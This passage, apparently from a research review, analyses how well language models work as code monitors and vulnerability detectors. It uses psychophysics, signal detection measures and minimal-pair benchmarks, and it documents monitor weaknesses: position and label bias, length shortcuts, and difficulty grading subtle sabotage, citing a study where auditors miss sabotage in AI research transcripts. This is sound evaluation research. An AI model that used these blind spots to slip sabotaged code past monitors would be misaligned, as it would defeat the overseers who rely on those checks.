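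How researchers extract the verdict can also matter. Cichoń and Dmitruk read it from a required line in the answer, then repeated the scoring with other AI models that read the whole analysis and reported its conclusion. For most models the two methods gave almost the same pair-correct, with a median change of 0.1 points. But one modified version of gpt-oss-20b often wrote an analysis that contradicted its verdict line, and its pair-correct rose from 0.6% to between 16% and 18% when the whole analysis was scored. Length limits on the answer can also cause missing verdicts. gpt-5.2 gave no verdict in 19% of its answers at 1,024 tokens, the limit in PrimeVul's released settings, but always gave one at 32,768 tokens.

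### Asking about the versions singly or together

A model can also see both versions in one prompt and judge each separately. Unlike in forced choice, it can flag both or neither. In *SV-TrustEval-C*, Li, Branco and colleagues (2025) compared this with showing each version in its own prompt. They built their benchmark mainly from Juliet, a public collection of synthetic C programs with known flaws, and replaced names such as "good" and "bad" that would give the answer away.

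In the benchmark's base scenario, the model has to say whether an original Juliet function is vulnerable. The counterfactual scenario uses altered versions of the programs, which the model has to classify as safe, vulnerable, or harmless only because they no longer do their job. When related questions shared a prompt, the score of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the eleven models in the benchmark, rose from 60.7% to 86.2% in the base scenario and fell from 36.9% to 12.3% in the counterfactual one.

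Li and colleagues suggest that the model had seen Juliet in training, where safe and vulnerable versions often appear side by side. Seeing both versions together again would help it with the original programs but not the altered ones. They take the results as evidence that the model matches patterns instead of reasoning about the code.

The size of both changes is uncertain because the scoring is unclear. Li and colleagues write that they counted a pair as correct only if every answer in it was right. But the 60.7% is the simple average of Llama's accuracy on vulnerable functions (55.2%) and on safe ones (66.3%), and the share of pairs with both answers right could be at most 55.2%. The 36.9% likewise matches the model's accuracy on individual counterfactual questions.

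If the figures for shared prompts count whole pairs, the base scenario improved by more than the paper reports, but the fall in the counterfactual scenario could be an artifact of the scoring. A model that independently gets each question right 36.9% of the time would get both questions in a pair right 13.6% of the time, which is close to 12.3%. The base result is decent evidence that presentation affects this model's accuracy on a dataset it may have memorized. The counterfactual result is much weaker evidence that seeing the versions together lowers accuracy.

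### The order of the options

Forced choice has no flagging criterion, but a judge can still favor a program because it comes first or second. Jiang and colleagues found that moving the correct answer between positions changed accuracy by up to 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to choose the second answer on all three types of task in the benchmark. Qwen3-32B did better with the correct answer first when judging new programs, but with it second when judging repairs. Position affected Gemini 2.5 Pro the least.

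Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, reran the same benchmark with smaller models. On new programs, Qwen3-4B was right 67.5% of the time when the correct one came first and 75.4% when it came second. The gap was 5 points for repairs and 13 for unit tests. (They also report that a general-purpose Qwen set-up answered in the required format only about 44% of the time, so these rates may leave out many pairs.)

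Labels had a similar effect. When Zhao and colleagues added a note describing the first program as a refined revision, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose to 76.7% if that program was the correct one and fell to 65.5% if it wasn't. Calling one version "the patched code" in a test could distort the results in the same way.

The usual remedy is to counterbalance, by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. A judge that always picks the second program then gets 50%, as it should. Averaging doesn't fully recover what a biased judge can do, though. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 gets 76% right. If it had a strong preference for the second position, it might get 39% right with the faulty program first and 96% with it second, for an average of 67%. Signal detection theory can correct for this by treating "first" as the response to be scored:

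d′ = (z(*H*) − z(*F*)) / √2

Here *H* is how often the judge picks the first program when it is correct, and *F* is how often the judge picks the first when the second is correct. In the example, *H* is 0.39 and *F* is 0.04, so the formula recovers a d′ of about 1. When the bias is as small as Qwen3-4B's on new programs, averaging and the formula give nearly the same proportion correct.

Another approach is to discard the pairs on which the judge's choice changes when the order is swapped. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, asked models to predict which of two AI-written answers a developer had preferred, which is more a question of taste than of correctness. On coding chats, Llama 3.1 70B was 28% accurate overall and 67% accurate on the pairs where it made the same choice in both orders. An overall figure so far below 50% suggests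 that the researchers counted inconsistent answers as errors, which would mean Llama was consistent on only about 42% of pairs. GPT-5's accuracies were 52% and 62%, which implies that it was consistent on about 83%. Reporting only the consistent pairs would have made Llama look like the better judge, because it would have left out most of the pairs that Llama couldn't judge reliably.

Mittal and colleagues found no such gap for reward models, which give each answer a numerical score, because the order can't affect the comparison. Within-pair ranking has the same advantage if the model scores each version in a separate prompt. Order effects also occur outside code. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models choosing between two summaries picked the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs.

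The order in which two programs are shown is likely to matter more when they are hard to tell apart, though none of these studies used sabotaged code or minimal pairs. In Zhao and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the easiest new programs differed by less than 1 percentage point between the two orders. On the hardest, it was 40% with the correct program first and 52% with it second.

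## Detection thresholds and the problem of grading subtlety

A monitor's hit rate depends on the faults in the test as well as on the monitor, because blatant faults are presumably easier to catch than subtle ones. Psychophysicists deal with a similar problem by varying the strength of a stimulus, such as the loudness of a click, and recording how often a person detects it at each strength. The resulting curve is called the psychometric function, and the detection threshold is the strength at which it reaches a stated rate, often 50%. For a code monitor, the threshold would be the degree of subtlety at which the monitor catches, say, half of the faults.

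### The four parameters of the curve

Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, give the general form as

ψ(*x*) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × *F*(*x*; α, β)

Here *x* is the strength of the stimulus and ψ is the proportion of positive or correct responses. *F* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The threshold parameter α sets where *F* rises, and the slope parameter β sets how steeply.

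The guess rate, γ, is the proportion of positive or correct responses when there is no signal. In a two-option forced-choice test it is 0.5, because guessing is right half the time. In a yes/no test it is the false-alarm rate. The lapse rate, λ, is the proportion of errors that remain however strong the signal is, for instance because the person blinked. In a two-option forced-choice test with a lapse rate of 0.02, the curve runs from 50% correct to 98%, and the midpoint of *F* corresponds to 74%.

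Lapses are rare in a careful experiment, but ignoring them can badly distort the curve. Wichmann and Hill give the example of an observer who gets the first 49 trials at the strongest level right and misses the 50th. If the lapse rate is fixed at 0, that one error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. A curve that has to reach 100% assigns almost no probability to a miss on an obvious stimulus, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to accommodate it. When the lapse rate is free to vary, it is estimated at 0.014 and the slope is 1.062. Wichmann and Hill cap the rate at 0.06 and suggest encouraging or replacing an observer whose true lapse rate is higher.

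A code monitor can also fail for reasons that have little to do with how subtle a vulnerability is, as when a length limit cut off gpt-5.2's answers before it had given a verdict.

### Detection thresholds and flagging thresholds

A detection threshold is a stimulus strength, measured in units such as decibels, that the experimenter finds by testing. In a yes/no task, it depends on the flagging threshold, which is a suspicion score that the operator chooses.

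Suppose harmless items produce normally distributed evidence with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a fault of strength *x* raises the mean to *x*. A monitor that flags everything above 1.28 has a false-alarm rate of 10%. It catches half of the faults with a strength of 1.28, so its 50% detection threshold is 1.28. If the operator raises the flagging threshold to 2.33, the false-alarm rate falls to 1% and the detection threshold rises to 2.33, even though the monitor discriminates exactly as well as before. A yes/no detection threshold therefore means little without the false-alarm rate.

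Forced choice avoids this because the same monitor would pick the faulty item 75% of the time at a strength of 0.95, wherever the operator set the flagging threshold.

### Constant stimuli and staircases

The older way to find a threshold is the method of constant stimuli. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) calls it the method of constants. The experimenter chooses several levels in advance, presents each one many times in random order, and fits a curve to the results. Suppose a person listens to 20 clicks at each of five levels and hears 1 at 58 decibels, 4 at 60, 11 at 62, 17 at 64 and all 20 at 66. The detection rate is 20% at 60 decibels and 55% at 62, so a straight line between those points puts the 50% threshold at about 61.7 decibels.

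This method shows the whole curve, so the experimenter can check its shape. Levitt's rule of thumb is to cover the range from about 10% to 90% detection, and finding that range often takes a preliminary experiment. If the experimenter needs only the threshold, most trials are wasted on levels far from it.

A staircase concentrates the trials near the threshold, where they are useful. Cornsweet (1962) explains the method in *The Staircase-Method in Psychophysics*, using the same task of hearing a click. The experimenter makes the next click quieter after each "yes" and louder after each "no", so the level soon reaches a plateau and then stays close to it. In Cornsweet's 30-trial example, the threshold was between 61 and 62 decibels.

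If the step is too large, the person alternates between yes and no as the click jumps from one side of the threshold to the other. If it is too small, long runs of identical answers add little information. Cornsweet recommends a step that produces no more than two to four identical answers in a row before a reversal.

A simple staircase settles at the 50% level, and Levitt described variants that settle elsewhere. In one, the experimenter lowers the level only after two detections in a row and raises it after any miss. This staircase settles where a move down is as likely as a move up. If the detection rate there is *p*, then *p*² = 0.5, so *p* is 0.707. Requiring three detections in a row gives 0.794. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) describes another variant, which uses steps of different sizes. If each step up is three times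 as large as each step down, the staircase settles at the 75% level, because 0.75 × 1 equals 0.25 × 3.

People can work out how a staircase operates, and Cornsweet points out that someone could produce plausible data with their eyes closed. He addresses this by running two staircases at once and picking between them at random on each trial. The problem mostly disappears for a language model that receives every item in a fresh prompt, because it has no earlier trials to learn from.

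Levitt lists four assumptions behind these methods but considers only one essential for a staircase, which is that the proportion of positive responses rises steadily with the level of the stimulus, at least over the range tested. This assumption almost certainly holds for clicks.

### Thresholds for AI models that look at images

Researchers have applied these methods to AI models, mostly with images, where the strength of a stimulus is easy to control. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed models images of visual noise and asked whether they contained a pattern. They filtered the noise to particular levels of fineness and used 160 levels of contrast, from 0 (a blank image) to 0.8. They also tried 25 wordings of the question. For each wording and level of fineness, they fitted a Weibull curve to the share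 of yes answers:

P(*c*) = 1 − e^(−(*c*/α)^β)

Here *c* is the contrast, and the detection threshold is the contrast at which the curve reaches 50%.

None of the models matched human vision in both the shape and the scale of its sensitivity. The correlation between each model's sensitivity and human sensitivity across levels of fineness ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. The thresholds had some predictive value, at least for the two models whose results the paper shows. Both lost the most accuracy at classifying images when the researchers removed detail or added noise at the levels of fineness where measured sensitivity was highest.

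The Weibull formula here has no guess rate or lapse rate, so the fitted curve must start at 0% and approach 100%. If a model answered yes to 30% of blank images, the fit would treat those answers as detections and tend to put the threshold too low. The wording of the question also changed the results, a lot for some models and less for others. A yes/no test can't show whether a new wording changed what the model could detect or only how readily it answered yes. The wordings also weren't all equivalent. One asked about "a noise" and another about "a motif", and a model could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second for an image of filtered noise.

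*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a multimodal model had to compare two noise patches side by side. One patch has a contrast of 0.28 + Δ/2 and the other has a contrast of 0.28 − Δ/2. The sign of Δ determines the right answer, and its size determines how strong the evidence is. In both studies, the experimenters knew the strength of every stimulus before any model was shown it.

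### FLIPACT, a graded scale for a judgment in words

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built a scale of this kind for text. They wanted to know whether models that make poor choices about when to act fail to recognize when action is warranted, or recognize it but are too reluctant or too eager to act.

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model acts too rarely or too often. On When2Call, an existing test of when a model should call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on cases that need the tool and cases that don't. The models' criteria, *c*, were +0.76 and −0.64, where a higher value means a model calls the tool less readily. These values imply that gemma-2-9b called the tool in roughly 40% of the cases that needed it and 10% of those that didn't, compared with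 roughly 86% and 58% for Phi-3.5-mini. Gemma-2-9b should therefore call the tool more often, and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

The new test, FLIPACT, asks whether using a particular tool is a wise choice in a particular situation. Each situation has a state *v*, a whole number whose ideal value is 0. Each tool moves the state in a direction δ, which is +1 or −1, by an amount μ of 1, 2 or 3. The evidence score is how much closer to the ideal the tool brings the state:

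ΔU = |*v*| − |*v* + δμ|

The right answer is Yes if ΔU is above 0. The scores run from −3 to +3. Many of the questions come in sets of four, with two tools and two states:

| State of the room | Tool | ΔU | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very dry (−2) | Humidifier (+2) | +2 | Yes |
| Very dry (−2) | Industrial dehumidifier (−3) | −3 | No |
| Dangerously wet (+3) | Humidifier (+2) | −2 | No |
| Dangerously wet (+3) | Industrial dehumidifier (−3) | +3 | Yes |

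Flipping the state changes a few words of the question and reverses the answer. A model that has learned what a humidifier does but doesn't use the state of the room will get one of the two humidifier questions wrong. Similarly, a monitor that relies on the text shared by both samples in a minimal pair gets one of them wrong.

Language models estimated each tool's direction and strength, and a program then computed all the scores and answers. No person checked them. When another model re-annotated 150 tools, all its strength ratings were within one step of the recorded ones, but only 67% matched exactly. Such errors seem to matter little for comparing models, because the ranking of the models stayed almost the same when Dong and colleagues altered the strengths enough to change 26% of the right answers. A simple classifier that used only the words of the question did no better than chance.

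The researchers gave 1,880 questions to 44 open models, with between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, and fitted this curve to each model's answers:

P(Yes) = σ(*a*(ΔU − τ))

The logistic function σ is another S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The slope *a* is the model's sensitivity, and τ is the score at which the curve crosses 50%. The paper's term for τ is "criterion", though a psychophysicist might call it a threshold, since it is a point on the stimulus scale. The boundary between right and wrong actions is the same for every model, so a positive τ means a model outputs Yes less often than it should.

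Sensitivity mostly rose with model size within a family, for example from 0.34 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.58 for the 32-billion-parameter one. It correlated with d′ on three of four other tests of when to act (correlations of 0.67 to 0.70), but not on the fourth. τ was positive for 18 of the 21 models for which the data determined it well. All 21 were tested with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

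The criterion didn't carry over reliably to other tests. Its correlation with *c* on When2Call was −0.01. In FLIPACT, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini were biased against answering Yes (τ = +2.91 and +1.85), even though Phi-3.5-mini called tools too readily on When2Call.

Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion with little effect on sensitivity. They added a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations that made it more likely to say Yes, then trained an unaltered copy to imitate the result. For Qwen3-8B, this moved τ from +2.33 to −2.11, while *a* did not change significantly (0.47 to 0.55). Training on the right answers instead raised *a* to 1.09 and brought τ close to 0. These results separate the criterion from sensitivity more cleanly than Cacioli's temperature changes did. However, most of the shift on FLIPACT was a preference for the word "Yes", since it largely reversed when the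 question asked whether using the tool would be a mistake.

### When the response is a step

The models responded to the sign of the evidence and ignored its size. These are the median shares of Yes answers for the 21 models:

| ΔU | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The rate of Yes answers jumps between −1 and 0 and is nearly flat on either side. The jump was significant in 19 of the 21 models, and no model answered Yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. The jump comes one unit too early, because the models accepted actions at 0 about as often as helpful ones. Every question at 0 involves a tool that works in the right direction but slightly overshoots, such as an ice bath for someone who is slightly hot. A step function with one rate on each side predicted new answers about as well as the logistic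 curve, which did reliably better for only 3 of the 21 models.

A detection threshold therefore measures little here. If a model's answers change all at once between −1 and 0, its threshold could be anywhere in that gap, and the data can't determine a slope. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of Yes answers never reached 50%, so τ describes the fitted curve and not a strength at which the model said Yes half the time. In the four-parameter function, a model that says Yes to 15% of harmful actions and 47% of helpful ones has a guess rate of 0.15 and a lapse rate of 0.53, almost nine times Wichmann and Hill's limit.

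The seven levels also added little information beyond how often each model answered Yes to helpful actions and to harmful ones. Dong and colleagues calculated d′ and *c* from those two rates, and the ratio *c*/d′ predicted τ with a correlation of 0.999. They advise readers to rely only on the sign of τ and on how it ranks the models.

A perfect respondent would also produce a step, from 0% at ΔU = 0 to 100% at +1, because the right answer depends only on the sign of ΔU, so a step is not necessarily a fault in the models. A person's detection rate for clicks rises gradually with loudness because noise in the nervous system can mask a faint click more easily than a loud one. Nothing similar hides a small benefit. It is probably about as easy to see that a heater suits a slightly cold room as a dangerously cold one. ΔU measures how much an action helps, which need not match how hard it is to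 recognize that the action helps.

### What a threshold for code would need

No published study appears to have estimated a detection threshold for a code monitor. An estimate would require a scale that ranks faults by subtlety independently of the monitor's scores, just as a sound's decibel level doesn't depend on who is listening. If researchers called a fault subtle because the monitor gave it a low score, the detection rate would fall with subtlety by definition. Each monitor would also have its own scale, so researchers couldn't compare thresholds across monitors. Ranking the faults by a second monitor's scores would avoid the circularity, but the resulting curve would partly measure how similar the two monitors are.

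Another advantage of clicks is that an experimenter can make one louder without changing anything else. Code faults that differ in subtlety usually differ in other ways too, and they are often in different programs.

The number of lines or characters that differ between the harmful and harmless versions can be counted without running a monitor, but it is an imperfect scale for subtlety because a small edit can have a large effect. If a program locks an account when `failures >= 5`, changing `>=` to `<=` alters one character. The program then locks out people who have made no mistakes and lets an attacker with more than five failures keep guessing. Renaming a variable throughout the same program could change a hundred lines without affecting what it does.

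Edit size may also fail to separate many faults. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) uses a set of 400 programming tasks with deliberately inserted faults. Changing a single token (a word or symbol of code) is enough to repair 50.2% of the tasks, and 98% need changes to at most four. A scale based on edit size would put half of these tasks at the same level, however much they differed in difficulty.

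Monitors would also have to meet Levitt's essential assumption by catching larger edits more often than smaller ones. Even if they did, they might be reacting to length, since the repaired version is longer in 81.1% of PrimeVul's training pairs, according to *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026).

Other studies grade faults by their consequences. *BuggyMLE* (2026) inserted bugs into machine-learning code. It called a bug visible if it worsened the scores an AI agent could check while working, and silent if it affected only the final test predictions. All ten models in that analysis repaired silent bugs less often than visible ones. This grading doesn't depend on a monitor's score, but it has only two levels, and it concerns repair by agents that could run the code. A monitor that only reads the code would not see the scores, so visible bugs might be no easier for it to find than silent ones.

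Sabotage can also be graded by severity, but this has the same weakness as ΔU. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) compares how far sabotage changed the final report of a research project with how well human auditors detected it. The correlation was 0.51 when detection was measured by how much more suspicious auditors were of the sabotaged version than of the honest one. It was 0.30 when detection was measured by the share of the main sabotage mechanisms that the auditors together identified. The paper concludes that neither comparison clearly establishes that more severe sabotage is easier to audit.

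## Vulnerable functions and their patched versions

Fixed security vulnerabilities are the largest public source of minimal pairs in code. A script can extract most of the pairs from a project's history by copying a function as it was just before and just after a published fix. Because nobody has to write or hide a flaw, the collections contain thousands of pairs. But the vulnerabilities were accidental, so a model's scores on them are only indirect evidence of how well it would detect deliberately planted code.

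The collections overlap, so low scores on several of them aren't independent results. PrimeVul's test set has 435 pairs. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) introduces JitVul, which is built from 879 PrimeVul vulnerabilities and keeps each function's whole repository so that a model can look up the surrounding code. Cichoń and Dmitruk pooled 5,705 pairs of C and C++ functions: 1,756 from PrimeVul, 1,408 from a public archive of faults that researchers have reproduced by running the program, and 2,541 from fixes that Cichoń and Dmitruk collected themselves.

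The first scores on PrimeVul's pairs, in 2024, were very low. According to Cichoń and Dmitruk, the 7-billion-parameter models that Ding and colleagues had trained as detectors got 1.6% to 3.0% of pairs correct and judged both versions harmless in 84% to 88%. These models had probably learned to judge nearly every function harmless because most functions in PrimeVul are. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 12.9% of pairs correct.

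### Sixty-eight models under one protocol

Cichoń and Dmitruk ran the broadest comparison so far. They gave every model the same instructions and one function at a time. They tested seven models, accessed through online services, on pairs from six sets: PrimeVul, JitVul, two other sets built from fixes, a hand-picked set of 33 pairs, and the pooled set. They also tested 61 open models, with 1.5 billion to 36 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs from the pooled set.

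Across the 42 combinations of seven models and six sets, pair-correct ranged from 6% to 25% and F1 from 0.36 to 0.68. The two measures had little to do with each other, with a rank correlation of 0.16. F1 mostly followed the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions (a correlation of 0.86). These are the results for the seven models on the 1,000 pooled pairs, with d′ calculated from each model's hit rate and false-alarm rate:

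| Model | Pair-correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score (points) | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 12.6 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| qwen3-8b | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
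| gpt-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| qwen3-coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 2.6 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

gpt-5.2 and Opus 4.8 reversed equally few pairs. They differ in what they did with the pairs they couldn't separate. gpt-5.2 nearly always flagged both versions, while Opus cleared both in 27% of all pairs. F1 favors gpt-5.2, and both pair-correct and the net score favor Opus. On d′ they are nearly level, but their criteria are too far apart for these data to settle which model discriminates better.

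Of the 68 models, 37 had net scores indistinguishable from zero, with flag rates ranging from 3% to 100%. All 37 were among the 61 open models, so this finding is about fairly small models. The seven models in the table all scored above zero on the pooled pairs, though DeepSeek-V3.2 barely did.

64 of the 68 models gave both versions of a function the same verdict more often than they would have if the two verdicts were independent. Three of the other four flagged every function, so their verdicts can't be tested for independence. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both versions determines the verdict. That fits the 37 models, but it is too strong for the best ones, which do respond to a minority of fixes. Opus gave the two versions different verdicts in about 20% of pairs, and in 90% of those it flagged the vulnerable one. For Grok, the figures are 29% and 87%.

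Model size was a poor predictor of performance. The best open model, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen modified to not refuse requests, had a net score of 21.9 points, about the same as Grok's. Specialized training didn't help either, and seven models tuned for security work scored only between −3 and +4 points. One of them flagged 96% of functions and got only 4% of pairs correct. It appears to be the same model that reached 21% in its developers' own test, where a judge model scored the explanation.

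Written reasoning looks more promising. Fifteen open models had a net score above 5 points, and 14 of them reason at length before giving a verdict. But 11 of the 15 are Qwen models or derived from one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the model family.

The rankings are only approximate. When Cichoń and Dmitruk compared models next to each other in each set's pair-correct ranking, only 3 of 36 comparisons showed a reliable difference. The net score of the small qwen3-8b averaged 9.0 points over the six sets, ahead of gpt-5.2 at 5.6 and not far behind Grok and Opus at 11.4.

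### When the model sees both versions

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a broad test of 26 models on programming tasks, reports much higher scores on 200 PrimeVul pairs. GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of the pairs correct, and GPT-5 got 80.3%. DeepSeek-R1 got 81.7% (72.5% for a later release), compared with 17% on Cichoń and Dmitruk's sample of PrimeVul pairs. Changes to the model can't explain a gap that large.

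The most important difference is probably in the prompt. Gao and colleagues showed the model both versions together and had it label each one. A model could still flag both, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 72% of pairs. But GPT-4.1 gave the two versions different labels in 98% of pairs, treating the task almost as a forced choice, and chose correctly 93% of the time.

GPT-4.1 did far worse when it saw one function at a time. In another part of the same study, Gao and colleagues tested it on a roughly balanced set of 200 functions, and it was right 59.8% of the time. The two results are compatible because comparing the versions cancels out what they share. An accuracy of 59.8% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. If the evidence from the two versions of a function differs by that much on average and has a correlation of 0.94, a model that compares them will choose correctly about 93% of the time.

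No experiment has isolated the joint prompt as the cause, and other things differ too. Gao and colleagues averaged over three wordings of each prompt, and on vulnerability detection GPT-4.1 did much better with one wording than with the other two. They also don't state the order in which the versions appeared, which makes it harder to explain an odd result at the bottom of the table. GPT-3.5 reversed 48% of pairs and got 13% correct, whereas a model that guessed would reverse about as many as it got right if the order varied. GPT-3.5 may have preferred one position in a fixed order, or it may have taken the added code in the patched version as the suspicious part.

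The high scores are still useful evidence that several models can usually tell which of two versions is the repaired one. A monitor that reviews an edit to an existing file sees the old and new versions, so it could use the same ability. However, it would not know whether either version was faulty, and a monitor that reads a newly written program has nothing to compare it with.

### The length shortcut

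A model that sees both versions can also do well by comparing only their lengths. Calling the shorter version vulnerable would be right for about 87.5% of the 1,000 pooled pairs and 81.1% of PrimeVul's training pairs. Only 3 of the 26 models in Gao and colleagues' test scored above 81.1%, though the models may not have used length at all.

The shortcut also affects any classifier trained on such pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple one on how often each name and symbol occurs in a function, with no information about what the code does. It ranked 73% of pairs correctly. Its accuracy was about 85% on pairs whose functions differed in length by more than 5%, and 64% on the 564 pairs closer in length. It had mostly learned what added code looks like, so on the 125 pairs in which the fix had removed code, it was right only 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

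Even a model that judges one function at a time could use a related shortcut, treating any visible check as a sign of careful programming without working out whether the check covers the dangerous line. Pairs in which the fix removes or replaces code would help reveal this, but they make up only an eighth of the pooled set.

### Do low scores mean that models can't discriminate?

Models may score low because they can't tell a vulnerable function from its patched version. The tests may instead be unfair, because the labels are wrong or because nobody could judge many of the functions without seeing more of the program.

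Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, give an example of how missing context can mislead a model. A function builds a message and stores its length in a number type that can't hold a value above 65,535. If the message is longer, the stored length wraps round to a small value, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. The patch switches to a larger number type. When GPT-4o was given only the patched function, it still flagged it, because the call to reserve memory might fail and leave an empty pointer. The function makes that call through a helper, `erealloc`, which stops the program if the memory isn't available. GPT-4o's objection was still reasonable, because the helper's code is outside the function it was shown.

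The worry also applies to the unpatched function, where a flag would have counted as correct. So missing context can lead to correct verdicts for the wrong reason as well as false alarms. A model that treats unseen code as unsafe will flag both versions, and one that treats it as safe will clear both. Both patterns are common among the 68 models.

Li and colleagues built CORRECT, a set of 2,000 pairs that also includes the definitions of the functions and data types each piece of code uses. Of the 13 models they tested on it, DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate, at 67%. They also report a precision of nearly 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of about 10%. If all three figures are for the same model, its hit rate was roughly 45% and its net score was about 35 points, well above anything in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test.

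The added context may not be the only reason, because the scoring was different too. A judge model read each explanation and checked whether it identified the true cause of the vulnerability. For the patched version, the judge checked whether the explanation described the repaired fault as still present. This scoring makes it harder for a model to get credit for a detection, but it should also remove false alarms about other issues. A patched function is only known to be free of the one fault the maintainers repaired, so a model that flags it for another reason could be right.

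The explanations show why models flagged patched code as vulnerable. Li and colleagues found that only about 9.5% of false positives came from failing to notice the fix. In most of the others, the model noticed the fix but wrongly decided that it was incomplete. Yildiz and colleagues also found that models tended to over-analyze newly added checks and raise problems that weren't there. In these cases the models misjudged what the new lines achieve, which can happen even when a model has plenty of context.

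### JitVul's agents

JitVul allows a more direct test of context, because Yildiz and colleagues ran the same two models with and without it. In one condition, the prompt included up to five related functions that call the target function or that it calls. In another, the model worked as an agent and could look up callers, called functions and definitions as it went. These are the pair-correct scores, with and without an instruction to solve the problem step by step:

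| Set-up | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, step by step | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | 1.0% | 15.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Related functions added | 1.0% | 18.7% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| Agent | 17.6% | 19.1% | 12.6% | 16.8% |

Adding related functions to the prompt made little difference. The agents did better, especially with the smaller model. Yildiz and colleagues conclude that agents are better at telling vulnerable functions from their patched versions.

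Their other figures make this doubtful. Precision was around 50% for every method, and half of the functions were vulnerable, so the hit rate about equaled the false-alarm rate and the net score was about zero. The methods differed in how often the models flagged functions. With the function alone and no further instructions, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.66, which at that precision means it flagged about 97% of functions. A null model that flags at random at that rate gets 3% of pairs correct. The GPT-4o agent's F1 of 0.58 implies that it flagged about 68%, and a null model with that rate gets 22% of pairs correct, more than the agent's 17.6%.

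The gain from step-by-step reasoning has the same weakness. Yildiz and colleagues also found that reversed pairs usually became more common as pair-correct scores rose, as the null model predicts. Small differences in precision could still hide a little real discrimination. With a precision of 52%, for example, the GPT-4o agent would have a net score of about 5 points. But the higher pair-correct scores are not good evidence that looking up context helped.

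Each version also came with the repository as it stood when that version appeared, so the rest of the project could have changed in between. With the basic prompt, the GPT-4o mini agent made an average of 5.85 lookups for a vulnerable function and 1.79 for a patched one. Yildiz and colleagues treat this difference as a sign of inconsistent analysis.

Another kind of context is a statement of what the code is meant to do. Cichoń and Dmitruk highlight a system by Wang and Huang (2026) in which several agents first write a "behavioural contract" for the code. It got 64% of the 435 PrimeVul pairs correct. In their survey, which leaves out *TREAT*, the best result from a single untuned model is about 22%. The number of agents probably doesn't fully explain the 64%, because an earlier system in which four GPT-4o agents examined the code in a mock trial got 18.6% on the same pairs. The contract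 may explain the difference, since many faults are only faults relative to some intended behavior. But the two systems probably differ in other ways, and pair-correct without the reversed rate is an incomplete measure for both.

### How much could wrong labels explain?

Many labels in older datasets were wrong. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a 2023 audit by Croft and colleagues as finding that 20% to 71% of labels were inaccurate. Li and colleagues cite the same range as the share that were accurate. Either way, most of the labels in the worst dataset were wrong.

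Newer sets have far fewer errors, too few to explain scores this low. In half of the 1,000 pairs that all 68 models judged, someone had reproduced the fault by running the program. A model that got only those pairs right would have a pair-correct score of 50%, but the highest score was 27%.

Reproducing a fault proves that the program has it, but not that a reader could see it in one function, since a crash may depend on what another function passes in. Cichoń and Dmitruk accept that some of their pairs cannot be decided from the function alone, and they recommend choosing pairs that can. Nobody has measured how well human experts do on these pairs, so the highest achievable score is unknown. It is probably well above most of the models' scores, since a classifier trained on the same models' internal activations ranks far more pairs correctly than the models' verdicts do.

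Undecidable pairs are also a poor explanation for the differences between models, because all 68 models read the same functions and their net scores still ranged from about −3 to +22 points. Whatever the highest achievable score is, most models scored far below the best one.

### Newer vulnerabilities and newer models

If the training data included some of these public vulnerabilities and fixes, that should have raised the models' scores, which makes the low ones more striking. Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, removed most of this advantage by collecting vulnerabilities disclosed from May 2025 onward, after the release of the four open language models they tested. They collected 263 pairs from Linux and Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, and checked the fixes by hand.

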